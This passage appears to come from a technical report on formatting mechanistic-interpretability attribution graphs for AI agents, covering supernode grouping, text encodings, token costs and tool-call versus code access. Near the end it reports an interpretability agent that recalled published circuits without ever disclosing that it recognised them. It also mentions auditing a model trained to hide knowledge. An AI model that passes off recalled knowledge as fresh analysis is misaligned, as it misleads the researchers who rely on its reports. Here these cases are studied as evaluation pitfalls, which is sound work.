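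Until then, a designer can combine the methods. Probe prompting, like grouping from labels, can put a feature that supports "Austin" and one that opposes it in the same "Texas" group, whereas ADAG's contributions distinguish them. For a graph from circuit-tracer, a script can estimate each feature's total contribution from the signed edges of the complete graph, as in the small example, without running the target model again. It can then split any group that contains both supporting and opposing features, so that their contributions don't cancel out. Dallas and Texas features still stay in separate groups whenever their labels distinguish them.

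## How should the reduced graph be written as text?

After grouping, a script has to combine many edges between features into one link between supernodes. It also needs a notation, an order and a set of ids. These choices can change what a reader concludes from the same graph.

### Adding up the edges between supernodes

Suppose supernode A has two members, which affect a feature in supernode B by +4 and −3. The net sum is +1 and the absolute sum is 7.

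The net sum predicts that switching off all of A will lower B's input by 1, as long as the attention patterns stay fixed. But it hides two strong effects that nearly cancel. Switching off only the supporting member would lower B's input by 4, and switching off only the opposing one would raise it by 3. The absolute sum, 7, shows how strong these effects are in total, but a reader who sees only that number can't tell whether A supports B, and might expect steering A to have seven times its real effect.

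The simplest solution is to write the positive and negative sums separately, as "+4 −3". The reader can add them to get the net sum, or ignore the minus sign and add them to get the absolute sum. This takes about two extra tokens, and only for links with edges of both signs.

Two sums are still not enough if B has several members. The +4 and −3 might go to the same feature in B, where they partly cancel, or to two different features, where they don't. A script can tell these cases apart by summing the effects on each member of B and then adding the absolute values of those sums. The result is 1 if the effects go to the same feature and 7 if they go to different ones. A result of 7 suggests that B contains features with different roles and should be split.

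Grouping can also create paths that don't exist in the original graph. If Dallas features activate one Texas feature while a different Texas feature promotes "Austin", the grouped graph will show a path from Dallas through Texas to "Austin", although no feature connects the two steps. Before writing out a path, the script should check that at least one member of the middle supernode has both a substantial input from the previous supernode and a substantial effect on the next.

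Grouping nodes can also create loops. An attribution graph has none, because its edges only run forwards through the model. But if the "Texas" group has nodes in layers 5 and 12, and the "capital" group has one in layer 8, the grouped graph can have links in both directions between them.

The script should calculate the sums from the complete graph, since edges too weak to survive pruning can add up to a strong link. If it has to drop some links, it should rank them by absolute sum, because "+4 −3" has a net sum of only 1 and would fall near the bottom of a ranking by net sum. The cut can be severe, as in *ADAG*, where the main diagram of the Dallas circuit shows only the 50 strongest links between groups.

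### The Dallas graph in three forms

Here is a small graph for the Dallas prompt, with five supernodes and the output. The weights are illustrative. In compact JSON, it looks like this:

```
{"nodes":{"A":"Dallas","B":"Texas","C":"capital","D":"say a capital","E":"say Austin","F":"output Austin"},
"edges":[["E","F",7],["D","F",2],["A","F",1],["B","E",6],["D","E",4,-3],["A","B",8],["C","D",9]]}
```

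The same graph as a table of labels and an edge list:

```
A Dallas
B Texas
C capital
D say a capital
E say Austin
F output Austin

E -> F +7
D -> F +2
A -> F +1
B -> E +6
D -> E +4 -3
A -> B +8
C -> D +9
```

And as an indented list traced backwards from the output, with each node's inputs below it:

```
F output Austin
  E say Austin +7
    B Texas +6
      A Dallas +8
    D say a capital +4 -3
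      C capital +9
  D say a capital +2
    C capital +9
  A Dallas +1
```

The token counts below are hand counts for cl100k_base, an OpenAI tokenizer. *Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) also uses this tokenizer to compare data formats.

| | Compact JSON | Edge list | Backward list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | About 85 | 65 | 58 |
| Looking up a node's label | Easy | Easy | Easy, but the node may appear several times |
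| Following a path to the output | Requires matching ids | Requires matching ids | Easy |
| Finding everything a node affects | One search for its id | One search for its id | Requires finding every copy |
| Seeing that two paths share a node | The id is the same | The id is the same | Easy to miss |

JSON uses only slightly more tokens than the edge list here because its links have no field names. Adding field names would bring it to roughly 130 tokens. Any program can also parse JSON.

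The backward list is the shortest of the three for this graph, but it repeats "say a capital" and everything below it, so a reader might count the input of 9 from "capital" twice. In a graph where every node affects all later ones, a backward list of n nodes has 2ⁿ⁻¹ lines, while an edge list has n(n − 1)/2. For 10 nodes, that is 512 lines against 45, and for 20 nodes, 524,288 against 190.

A script can avoid this by listing a node's inputs only the first time the node appears and writing "see above" after that. Each link then appears exactly once. This also keeps the script from running forever when the grouped graph contains a loop.

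A good compromise is to put all of a node's inputs on one line of the edge list, as in `F <- E +7, D +2, A +1`. This reduces the edge list from 65 tokens to 59 and keeps together what a reader needs for each step back. *Less is More* (2025) uses a similar layout, with a table of ids and labels followed by lines such as `0 -> 1, 2`, but groups edges by source.

### Does the encoding change a model's accuracy?

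In early experiments, the choice of encoding had a very large effect on accuracy. *Talk like a Graph* (Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi, 2023) tested Google's PaLM models on small random graphs in nine encodings. When asked which nodes were connected to a given node, the 62-billion-parameter model was right 19.8 percent of the time with a list of edges and 53.8 percent with a list of each node's neighbours, probably because the second encoding puts the answer in one place. However, the model was weak at such tasks in general. When asked whether an edge existed, it did worse than if it had always answered "no".

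Later models are less sensitive to how the graph is written. *Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 49 graph tasks with 100 graphs each. It separated three things that earlier work had often changed together: node names, structure (such as an edge list or an adjacency list, which gives each node's neighbours) and syntax. The largest model, gpt-oss-120B, scored 88 percent with plain text, JSON and code for the NetworkX library, and did worse only with code for another library, PyG. The smaller Qwen2.5 7B did best with JSON, at 34 percent.

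Structure mattered more than syntax for some models. Adjacency matrices, which have an entry for every pair of nodes, often lowered accuracy. Shuffling an edge list did more damage than shuffling an adjacency list, which keeps each node's neighbours together. Small models fine-tuned on graphs in one format were affected most. *Graph Property Inference in Small Language Models* (2026) also found that adjacency lists generally gave lower errors than edge lists, with some exceptions for Llama-3.2 3B.

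The benchmark in *GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to attribution graphs because some of its problems, such as shortest path and maximum flow, have weighted edges. It covers 24 problems in four encodings: ordinary prose, templated text, an adjacency matrix and an adjacency list. The table shows the average accuracy of five of the eight models.

| Model | Worst encoding | Best encoding | Difference in points |
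|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 27.4% | 29.4% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 47.6% | 3.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 62.1% | 71.3% | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 1.9 |
| o3-mini | 87.4% | 90.2% | 2.8 |

The encodings differ more on single tasks than they do on average. For checking whether two nodes of a sparse graph are connected, accuracy averaged over the models ranged from 60.5 to 89.1 percent depending on the encoding. Adjacency lists tended to work best for finding paths, which is what a reader does when tracing "Austin" back to "Dallas". Giving a model all four encodings at once lowered accuracy, with GPT-4o falling from 47.6 percent with its best encoding to 40.3 percent. A designer should therefore pick one form instead of adding a backward list to an edge list as a precaution.

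A graph's size can affect accuracy far more than its notation. *GraphOmni* (Xu, Jian and colleagues, 2025) combined seven encodings with nine prompt styles and found no combination that was best for every model. But on one task, listing nodes in breadth-first search order, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 95 percent on graphs of 5 to 10 nodes to 32 percent on graphs of 20 to 30.

### Readable names and compact formats

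The graphs in those experiments mostly have meaningless nodes. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) instead used facts from the public database Wikidata, such as "Sungkyunkwan University – country – South Korea". Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 125 questions from graphs of about 50 facts in seven formats. The score, F1, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well the answer's words match the correct ones.

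Five formats scored almost the same, between 0.580 and 0.589, although the longest took 2,383 tokens per graph and the shortest, plain sentences, took 644. The other two, JSON-LD and RDF/XML, scored about 0.50 and were the only ones that identified relations by codes such as P166 instead of names such as "award received". On questions that needed a single fact, the gap between the best and worst formats was 0.234 overall, but only 0.021 among the five with readable names. Canedo did not test JSON-LD with names added, so the syntax could have contributed, but the missing names are the more plausible cause. This is a reason to give an attribution graph readable labels, even if they take more tokens, before optimizing its syntax.

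The gap almost disappeared, falling to 0.036, on questions that needed three facts. This is weak evidence that format stops mattering for longer chains, because all the questions with three or more steps came from a different dataset. Only 16 of that dataset's 43 graphs contained the answer, so no format could have helped with the other 27.

The format also affected how well the models cited their evidence. Turtle, a format for linked data, had the highest answer score, but only 80 percent of its citations matched facts in the graph, the lowest share of any format. Pipe-separated tables had the highest share, at 91 percent. An agent that has to cite the edges behind its explanation may therefore do better with a plain table or edge list.

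Specialised compact formats are riskier. TOON removes most of JSON's quotation marks and brackets, and TRON defines the fields of repeated records once and then lists only their values. Kutschka and Geiger tested both with five tool-using open-weight models. When the models only had to read the formats, TRON saved up to 27 percent of tokens and TOON up to 18 percent. Average accuracy ranged from 3 points higher to 14 points lower with TRON, and fell by 1 to 9 points with TOON. When the models also had to write their tool calls in these formats, failed calls led to extra turns, and some models used more tokens than with JSON. An agent that reads a compact graph should still make its expansion calls in JSON.

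A smaller file can also take more tokens to search. McMillan (2026), in *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, had 11 models write database queries from descriptions in YAML, Markdown, JSON or TOON. Across 9,649 runs, the format made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Accuracy varied by only 2 to 5 points between formats for the three strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but by 20 points for Llama 4 Maverick. The TOON files were about 25 percent smaller than the YAML files, but agents that searched them used 38 percent more tokens. Each match returned denser text, and some models tried several search patterns from other formats before finding one that worked. An edge list with arrows should be easier to search, especially if the prompt includes an example search.

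### How far do these results carry over?

None of these experiments used attribution graphs, which are denser than most of the test graphs. Attribution graphs also have signed edges, and a negative edge changes the explanation instead of just making a path longer. Their labels let a model guess the answer from general knowledge. A question such as "How did the model reach 'Austin'?" also has no single correct answer that a program can compute.

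Keeping a node's inputs together is the practice most likely to remain helpful for attribution graphs, since tracing an output backwards means looking up the inputs of one node after another. Readable names should also help, though good labels make it easier to answer without reading the edges. Strong models perform only slightly differently with JSON and plain text, which suggests that either is fine. Rankings of formats for tasks such as counting triangles are of little use here.

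A designer can test the forms on questions that a script can answer, such as which supernode has the strongest negative effect on "say Austin". Replacing the labels with neutral codes in half of the questions would show how much the reader depends on the labels. A few hundred questions on real graphs would be more informative than another benchmark of random graphs.

### The order of the nodes

The evidence on order is mixed. *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* (2026) changed only the order of the nodes in 128-node graphs. A language model's accuracy was 94.0 percent when the relevant path came first and in order, 74.2 percent when the order was random, and 37.3 percent when the path was reversed and placed about three quarters of the way through. Canedo found a difference of only 0.006 between grouping the relevant facts together and scattering them at random, and no effect with 200 facts either.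 Canedo's stronger models and meaningful names may both explain the smaller effect.

Ordering the text by the graph's structure does not always help. *Why Do LLMs Fail at OCL Generation?* (2026) tested several ways to order the elements of software diagrams in text, from which models had to write formal rules. Breadth-first and depth-first orders often led to more errors in moving between the diagram's elements than simpler orders, such as listing all the classes first.

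For an attribution graph, it makes sense to start with the output, keep each node's inputs together and list the strongest inputs first. The most important links are then near the top, where truncation is least likely to remove them. Every graph should follow the same ordering rules, so that differences between two texts reflect differences between the graphs.

A fixed order can invalidate a test, however. Herbst and colleagues found a task in which the correct answer always divided the nodes into two consecutive blocks. Models fine-tuned on this data did worse when the nodes were randomly renumbered, apparently because they had learned the pattern. Similarly, if the right supernode is always second in the list, a reader can pick it without looking at the weights. Test graphs should therefore come in several orders.

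### Ids that lead back to the features

To steer a supernode, a script has to map a short id such as B back to the supernode's features. It should keep a separate table that lists each supernode's members by their original node ids, such as `20_15589_9`, and records the target model and the source set.

Including the members in the text takes many tokens. An id like that takes six tokens with cl100k_base, plus a separator, so the 19 grouped features in the human-annotated Dallas graph would take about 130 tokens, twice as many as the whole edge list above. Letting the reader request the members of one supernode when it needs them uses fewer tokens.

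An id should keep its meaning while the reader works with the graph. If a call returns a larger version of the graph, D must still refer to the "say a capital" supernode, or the reader's earlier notes will point to the wrong node. A supernode should get a new id when its members change. For small graphs, letters are safer than numbers because a line such as `4 5 4 -3` is easy to misread. Graphs with more than 26 supernodes can use ids such as S27.

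Any program that checks the reader's citations has to accept both ids and labels. Canedo's scoring program at first compared only labels, so models that correctly cited a node by its variable name got no credit. Fixing this raised the citation score for one format from 0.69 to 0.84.

### What to put in the header

A short header can give the reader what it needs to interpret the links. Here is an example, again with illustrative numbers:

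```
target: gemma-2-2b | source set: gemmascope-transcoder-16k
prompt: Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is
node threshold 0.8 | edge threshold 0.98
input shown 80% | omitted 12% | error 8%
+ is the sum of positive edges, - the sum of negative edges
```

Neuronpedia's schema has optional fields for both thresholds but none for the omitted and error shares, so a script has to calculate these from the complete graph. Omitted input comes from features that pruning removed or that belong to no supernode, and error input comes from error nodes. If the shown, omitted and error shares use the same weighting as the completeness score, the shown share (0.80 here) is the completeness of the grouped graph.

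The header separates the two kinds of missing input because an expansion call can return omitted features but can't explain an error node.

The shares in the header are averages, so they can hide a single poorly explained node. The edge list can show such a node by including two extra sources, as in `other -> F +2 -1` and `error -> F +2`. These lines take about 14 tokens per node and need no special notation.

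Summary statistics should get less space. A motif count, for example, is the number of times a small pattern of links occurs in a graph. The Dallas graph above contains one common pattern, the feedforward loop, in which "say a capital" affects the output both directly and through "say Austin". Motif counts can help researchers compare hundreds of graphs, but they leave out what the nodes mean, so a reader can't learn from them why this prompt led to "Austin".

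## Should an agent receive the whole graph or expand it call by call?

A third option is to give the agent the graph as a file that it searches with its own code, so that only what the code prints enters the context window.

A dump has to fit in the context window, so it usually contains a pruned or grouped graph. Expansion calls and code can use the complete graph, because it only has to fit in the computer's memory. With circuit-tracer's default limit of 7,500 feature nodes, a matrix with a four-byte number for every pair of features takes 225 megabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold.

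For most questions, the best approach is probably to put a small grouped graph in the context window and let the agent look up everything else. The evidence for this comes mainly from other kinds of graph and from tests with long inputs.

### A small set of expansion calls

Designers currently have to write most of these calls themselves. According to Glama's *NeuronScope MCP Server*, as of August 2026 circuit-tracer could export JSON but had no server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Neuronpedia had an API, but only an unofficial MCP adapter. NeuronScope's four tools let agents rank and switch off attention heads and neurons, but do not produce attribution graphs.

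Seven calls should cover most questions about a graph:

| Call | What it returns | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| `top(n)` | The most influential nodes, with labels | 20 nodes |
| `inputs(id, n, skip)` | The strongest incoming edges, with signs | 10 edges |
| `outputs(id, n, skip)` | The strongest outgoing edges, with signs | 10 edges |
| `members(id, n, skip)` | The features in a supernode, with their original ids | 15 features |
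| `examples(id, skip)` | A passage that activates the feature, and its top logits | 1 passage |
| `paths(a, b, n)` | The strongest paths from one node to another | 5 paths |
| `steer(id, factor)` | The most likely next tokens before and after the change | 5 tokens |

These limits keep most replies under about 300 tokens. The full evidence for a feature would take about four times as many, so `examples` returns one passage at a time. Every call except `steer` reads stored data. `steer` runs the target model again, so it is the only call that can test an explanation.

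The `paths` call can use the same shares as pruning, where the strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Since edges only run forwards through the model, a script can go through the nodes in order and store the strongest path to each one:

best(t) = max over s of best(s) × share(s→t)

The starting node has a value of 1. The script should do this with single features, because grouping can create false paths.

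Every reply also has to state what it leaves out. For `inputs`, this means the number of unlisted nodes, their positive and negative sums, and the input from error nodes. The reader also needs a way to get the rest, which `skip` provides.

An agent can miss an answer when a tool returns only part of a list and has no way to return the rest. Bai, Wang and Zhang (2026) give an example in *Knowledge Graphs as Files*, which tested agents on knowledge graphs that store facts as links between things such as authors and papers. One question asked for papers on data quality from the University of the Balearic Islands. The tool for listing a node's neighbours could return at most 20 of the university's 66 researchers. It reported the total and offered filters but had no way to request the next 20, and the agent never found the right paper.

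### The Dallas graph in five calls

A reader could trace the small grouped graph from the previous section as follows, with a limit of two edges per reply. The weights are illustrative, and "other" again stands for omitted input.

| Call | Listed in the reply | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| `inputs(F, 2)` | E "say Austin" +7, D "say a capital" +2 | 1 supernode +1, other +2 −1, error +2 |
| `inputs(E, 2)` | B "Texas" +6, D "say a capital" +4 −3 | other +1 |
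| `inputs(B, 2)` | A "Dallas" +8 | other +1, error +1 |
| `paths(A, F, 2)` | A → B → E → F 0.16, A → F 0.07 | nothing |
| `examples(B)` | A passage about Texas, top logits "Texas", "TX", "Texan" | 4 passages |

After three calls, the reader has a complete chain from "Dallas" through "Texas" and "say Austin" to the output. It could stop there and give a correct explanation that omits the shortcut, the direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin". That edge is only the third-strongest input to "Austin", so the limit of two excluded it, although the first reply did mention an unlisted supernode with a weight of +1.

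The fourth call returns the shortcut, a direct path from Dallas to the answer. If we treat each supernode as one node, the path through Texas has a strength of 7/15 × 6/14 × 8/10 = 0.16, where each fraction is an edge's share of the total input to its target. The direct path has a strength of 1/15, or about 0.07, so roughly 70 percent of Dallas's influence on the answer runs through Texas. The fifth call checks that the label "Texas" fits.

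For a graph this small, expansion calls waste effort. The edge list takes 65 tokens, fewer than the descriptions of the seven tools take, and a reader with the full list would see the shortcut immediately.

### Agents that traverse graphs

The most direct evidence that agents can use attribution graphs through tool calls comes from *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026), presented at two ICML workshops. In this system, several agents answer questions about a target model by following edges over several steps. A user might ask whether a prediction depends on spurious features, which tend to accompany the right answer but have no real connection to it. The agents receive written instructions and suitable tools, such as steering, for each kind of task, and need no extra training.

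In one test, the agents looked for spurious features in the circuits of probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state. In another, they tried to uncover knowledge that researchers had trained a model to hide. On both tasks, Circuit Oracle did about as well as methods designed for the task, or better. The results suggest that agents can get useful information from an attribution graph through tool calls. They don't show whether tool calls work better than giving the agent the whole graph, because the other methods didn't use the graph.

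*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ways of reading a graph, but with a different kind of graph. The goal was to find the step at which a team of agents had gone wrong. One agent reads the log of the failed run and builds a graph in which the nodes are actions and the edges show where a later action carried over an earlier mistake. A second agent receives this graph and works backwards along the edges, opening log entries as needed. It is told to blame an earlier step only if it can confirm from the log that the mistake was passed on.

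The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 125 logs.

| What the reader receives | Right step |
|---|---|
| The log, in one prompt | 46.4% |
| A simpler graph and the log, in one prompt | 52.0% |
| The adaptive graph and the log, in one prompt | 50.4% |
| The adaptive graph, with log entries on demand | 55.2% |

Opening entries on demand gained 4.8 percentage points with the same graph, but that is a difference of only six logs and could be due to chance. The graphs were also tiny, averaging 9.5 nodes, and the reader saw all the nodes at once. For an attribution graph, the equivalent is to provide all the supernodes at the start and let the reader open their members and passages. The experiment provides no evidence about expanding a large graph node by node.

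In runs with Claude Sonnet 4, the agent opened more than one log entry in 86.5 percent of cases and relied on the graph alone in only 1.6 percent. An agent with a lookup tool seems willing to check the graph against the log. However, the first entry it opened was also its final answer in 61.3 percent of cases. This may mean that the graph led it to the right entry, or that the agent rarely abandoned its first guess.

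Tool calls also work on graphs far too large for any context window. In *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis*, Capozzi and Helbing (2026) gave an agent a restricted set of tools for a graph of Swiss company records with over five million nodes. On 60 questions, the agent averaged 0.83 out of 1 for correctness, compared with 0.26 for the best system that searched the records as plain text. The comparison systems had no graph, so some of the gain comes from having a graph at all.

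### How accurately models read long inputs

Giving an agent the whole graph is useful only if the agent can find and combine the relevant lines. Leading models now accept about one million tokens, but how well they use inputs that long has changed quickly.

Finding a specified item in a long text is no longer much of a problem for the strongest models. In a common test, the model must reproduce a particular one of eight similar passages hidden in a long text. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey from March, reports large differences between models with the same advertised limit. At one million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5 percent, while GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 percent on texts of 512,000 to one million tokens. The software developer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 96.3 percent in that range later in the year.

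Following edges is harder. In the GraphWalks benchmark, the model receives a long list of edges and has to carry out a breadth-first search, which visits a node's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. On inputs above 128,000 tokens, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists scores of 80.0 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and 45.4 percent for GPT-5.5. For inputs between 256,000 and one million tokens, AnotherWrapper's *Graphwalks BFS (256K-1M)* (2026) lists 84.2 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, 77.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.2 percent for the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. (It also lists 100 percent for the older GPT-5.4, which is probably a mistake.)

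GraphWalks tasks resemble tracing "Austin" back to "Dallas", but their graphs have no weights to compare or labels to interpret. A pruned attribution graph is also usually shorter than a GraphWalks input. The scores suggest that the strongest models can follow most paths in a large graph supplied in full but still make errors, and that a cheap model needs a much smaller graph.

Accuracy also depends on how much of the input a question requires. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, compared three kinds of task. GPT-5 did well at finding one phrase in a long text, which requires only one place in the input. When it had to classify nearly every line and combine the results, it scored 44 percent on inputs of 131,000 tokens. When it had to compare nearly every pair of lines, it scored close to zero, even on inputs of only 32,000 tokens. Current models are stronger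 than GPT-5, but the order of difficulty is probably the same.

Questions about an attribution graph differ in the same way. To name the strongest input to "say Austin", a model has to find one line. To work out how much of the total support for "Austin" comes from features for place names, it has to consider every feature. To find features that do the same job, it has to compare pairs. A model that answers the first question well from a dump of 100,000 tokens may fail at the others.

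### Letting the agent query the graph with code

Code can do the exact parts of such questions. Consider the Texas feature from the section on pruning, which receives an input of 2 from one Dallas feature and 0.05 from each of forty others. An agent could find the small inputs with four lines of Python:

```
inputs = [e for e in links if e["target"] == texas]
total = sum(abs(e["weight"]) for e in inputs)
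small = [e["weight"] for e in inputs if abs(e["weight"]) < 0.02 * total]
print(len(small), round(sum(small), 2))
```

This prints `40 2.0`, which takes a few tokens, whereas listing the forty edges would take about 600. The output shows that the small inputs together are as strong as the one from Dallas.

Bai and colleagues ran the closest controlled comparison between tools and code. They used the same model (GPT-6 Luna) on 710 questions about three knowledge graphs and changed only how the agent could access the graph. The tools let the agent search for nodes, open a node and list up to 20 neighbours.

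| Access to the graph | Right first answer | Median input tokens | Median calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, one call at a time | 72.8% | 81,542 | 17 |
| The same tools, called from Python | 74.2% | 78,162 | 6 |
| Graph files and Python | 75.2% | 119,067 | 10 |
| Graph files and a single Python program | 69.0% | 158,224 | 12 |
| Graph files and text search, without Python | 68.3% | 205,260 | 14 |

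The top three results are close. Files with Python and tools called from Python differ by about seven questions, and Bai and colleagues ran each setup only once. Calling the tools one at a time was also slightly better at getting the right answers into the top 20 (79.5 percent, compared with 78.0 percent for files with Python).

Code helped more when the agent had to explore widely. On the 100 questions where both tool-using agents listed neighbours at least ten times, the agent given files and Python scored 9 points higher than the agent that called tools one at a time and 6 points higher than the agent that called tools from Python. On the other 610 questions, it led by only 1.3 and 0.2 points. The agent also needed to see its code's output and revise the code, since allowing only one program removed most of the benefit.

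It makes sense to offer an attribution graph's expansion calls as Python functions. In Bai and colleagues' test of five agents, the one that called tools from Python averaged 45 tool calls per question but used the fewest input tokens. It saw only what its programs printed. An agent with `inputs` as a function could open fifty nodes in a loop and print only the three that have a negative effect on "Austin".

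Code should help more as the graph grows. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a small open model on GraphWalks problems of up to 128,000 tokens and tested it on problems of 256,000 to one million tokens. The model did better on the longer problems when it could write code to search the graph in a file than when it had to read the graph in its prompt. This is because the same short program works for a graph of any size.

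Code alone is not enough when the agent has to judge what each item means. On the task of classifying nearly every line, *Recursive Language Models* reports that GPT-5 scored 36 percent with code alone and 56 percent when the code could also send pieces of the text to another language model. Without that option, agents resorted to keyword searches. In an attribution graph, a search for "Texas" would miss a relevant feature labelled "Houston and its suburbs".

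The labels are short enough for an agent to read. At five tokens each, the labels for 220 features take about 1,100 tokens, and the labels for all 7,500 features in a complete graph would take 37,500. The agent can print the labels once, decide which ones concern Texas, and use code to add up those features' edges.

### What each design costs

Suppose an agent makes 40 expansion calls and each reply has 300 tokens. The replies add 12,000 tokens to its context. But a language model receives the whole history again with every request, so it processes 300 tokens after the first call, 600 after the second and 12,000 after the last. In total, that is

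300 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 300 × 40 × 41 / 2 = 246,000 tokens

Most providers reduce this cost by caching the part of the input that has not changed since the last request. Bai and colleagues list GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $1 per million cached tokens. Of the 246,000 tokens, 12,000 are new and 234,000 can come from the cache, so the calls cost about 35 cents instead of $2.46.

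The table compares this with three dumps, assuming the same number of tokens per item. It counts only the graph's text, not the instructions or what the agent writes.

| Graph text | Tokens processed | Without caching | With caching, first question | With caching, each later question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exported file from the earlier example | 740,000 | $7.40 | $7.40 | $0.74 |
| A pruned graph | 100,000 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.10 |
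| A grouped graph with 64 supernodes | 10,000 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| 40 expansion calls | 246,000 | $2.46 | $0.35 | $0.35 |

Without caching, expanding the graph call by call costs more than twice as much as a dump of 100,000 tokens. With caching, it costs about a third as much as the dump for one question. The dump becomes cheaper from the fourth question about the same graph, as long as the provider keeps it in the cache. A grouped graph is cheaper than either.

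Requesting several nodes at once also saves tokens. If the agent makes the same 40 calls in eight batches of five, each batch adds 1,500 tokens and the total falls to 1,500 × 36 = 54,000. But the agent has to choose all five nodes in a batch before it sees the inputs of any of them.

Actual costs also include the agent's reasoning and code. In Bai and colleagues' full test, GPT-6 Astra, given graph files and Python, cost 42 cents per question and used a median of nine calls and 119,000 input tokens.

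### What each design misses

An agent that receives the whole graph can miss a weak but important edge among thousands of others. A pruned graph of 100,000 tokens has about 6,050 links, and the direct edge from Dallas to "Austin" would be one line among them. The agent may also overlook a node without leaving any trace, whereas a log of expansion calls shows which parts of the graph it saw.

Expansion calls have the opposite problem, because the reader never sees what it doesn't request. Suppose it always opens the three strongest inputs of a node, and these make up 60 percent of the node's total input. Going back three steps from the output, it follows only

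0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 22 percent

of the total strength of the three-edge paths, and needs up to 13 `inputs` calls. Opening five inputs that make up 75 percent raises this to 42 percent, with up to 31 calls. The number is lower when paths share nodes, but a reader that makes only a handful of calls will miss most of the graph.

Choosing nodes by their total influence on the output also helps, because direct edges can understate that influence, as they did for the Dallas feature in the pruning example. If each reply gives the influence of every node it lists, the agent can always open the most influential node it has not yet opened.

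Labels can also mislead an agent about what to open. An agent looking for Texas would have little reason to open a group like *ADAG*'s "Sacramento S-capitals", even if the answer depends heavily on it. A designer can reduce this risk by requiring the agent to open the ten most influential nodes, whatever their labels. A script can then calculate the opened nodes' share of the total influence and report it with the answer.

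Both designs have trouble with many small inputs. Pruning may remove all forty small inputs to the Texas feature from a dump, and an `inputs` call with a limit of ten would list at most nine of them. The reply's line on omitted input would show that a lot is missing, but not whether the missing features have anything in common. Code can group those features by label or layer and add up the input from each group.

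The main risk with code is a program that runs but gives a wrong result. In Bai and colleagues' test, 7.4 percent of the programs failed visibly, and the agent usually corrected them in its next program. But the agent gets no warning if it confuses the source and target of an edge or sorts the exported `influence` field in the wrong direction. Giving the agent tested functions for common operations avoids many of these errors. The agent also needs an isolated environment, because it can run any command.

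### Choosing by question and graph size

The size of the graph often determines the choice. A grouped graph with 64 supernodes takes about 10,000 tokens, so there is little reason not to send all of it. Between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, sending the whole graph is reasonable for a strong model, especially if there will be several questions. Cheaper models will probably do better with a grouped graph and expansion calls. Above 100,000 tokens, calls or code are usually better, even though the text may still fit. These limits are rough estimates based on the long-input tests.

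For a graph of medium or large size, the choice depends more on the question:

| Question about the Dallas prompt | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| What were the main steps? | A dump of the grouped graph |
| Does the "Texas" supernode really represent Texas? | `members` and `examples` |
| What activated one particular feature? | `inputs` on the complete graph |
| How much of Dallas's influence bypasses Texas? | Code |
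| Did anything unexpected contribute? | A dump of all labels, followed by calls |
| Which features also appear in the graphs for 49 other states? | Code |

Expansion calls alone are least suited to the question about unexpected contributions, since an agent can't request something it hasn't thought of. Code has the same weakness if the agent only searches for concepts it already suspects. A complete list of labels avoids this and takes little context.

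No published study compares all three designs on attribution graphs. *Circuit Oracle* compares tool calls on a graph with methods that use no graph. Bakish and colleagues compare one prompt with lookups, but their graphs have only about ten nodes. Bai and colleagues compare tools with code on graphs that are too large to include whole in a prompt. *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (2025), a large study of language models on graphs, includes agents that write code, but they predict a node's category rather than explain an output. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with 84 partly artificial circuits and 163 annotated components, but it tests how well agents explain a circuit that someone has already found.

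A fair comparison would also have to control for computation. An agent that makes 40 calls generates far more text than one that answers after a single prompt, and it can revise its explanation between calls. Some of the 4.8-point gain in Bakish and colleagues' experiment may come from this extra reasoning. To isolate the effect of expanding the graph call by call, the agent given the whole graph would need the same token budget and the chance to reread the graph and correct its answer.

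## How can one check that an agent's answer comes from the graph?

Any capable agent can name the Texas step in the Dallas prompt from general knowledge of geography, without opening the graph. It may also be able to describe the circuit from memory, since Lindsey and colleagues published it in 2025. A correct explanation of the Dallas prompt is therefore weak evidence that the agent used the graph. More informative tests are to change the graph and see whether the answer changes, or to have the agent predict the result of an experiment.

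### Recall and guessing

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the components of six circuits that researchers had already described. When they asked Claude directly, without any experiments, it listed the parts of GPT-2 small's circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences, with layer numbers and roles. For a task about which object is in which box, it did not recognise the published work but still guessed roughly the right mechanism.

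This recall was easy to miss because, during its normal work, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms and still got some components wrong. Asking a reader whether it already knows a circuit is therefore not a reliable check.

A reader can also attribute its own knowledge to the target model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, studied language models that receive another model's activations and describe them in words. On questions such as which currency a country uses, one reader was right 64 percent of the time, and the same model did equally well when it saw only the original text. The researchers then taught a reader facts about invented people that the target model had never seen. When asked about the target's activations, the reader gave those facts in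 12 to 50 percent of cases, depending on the method and the question. Some of these answers may have matched by chance, because each question had few possible answers.

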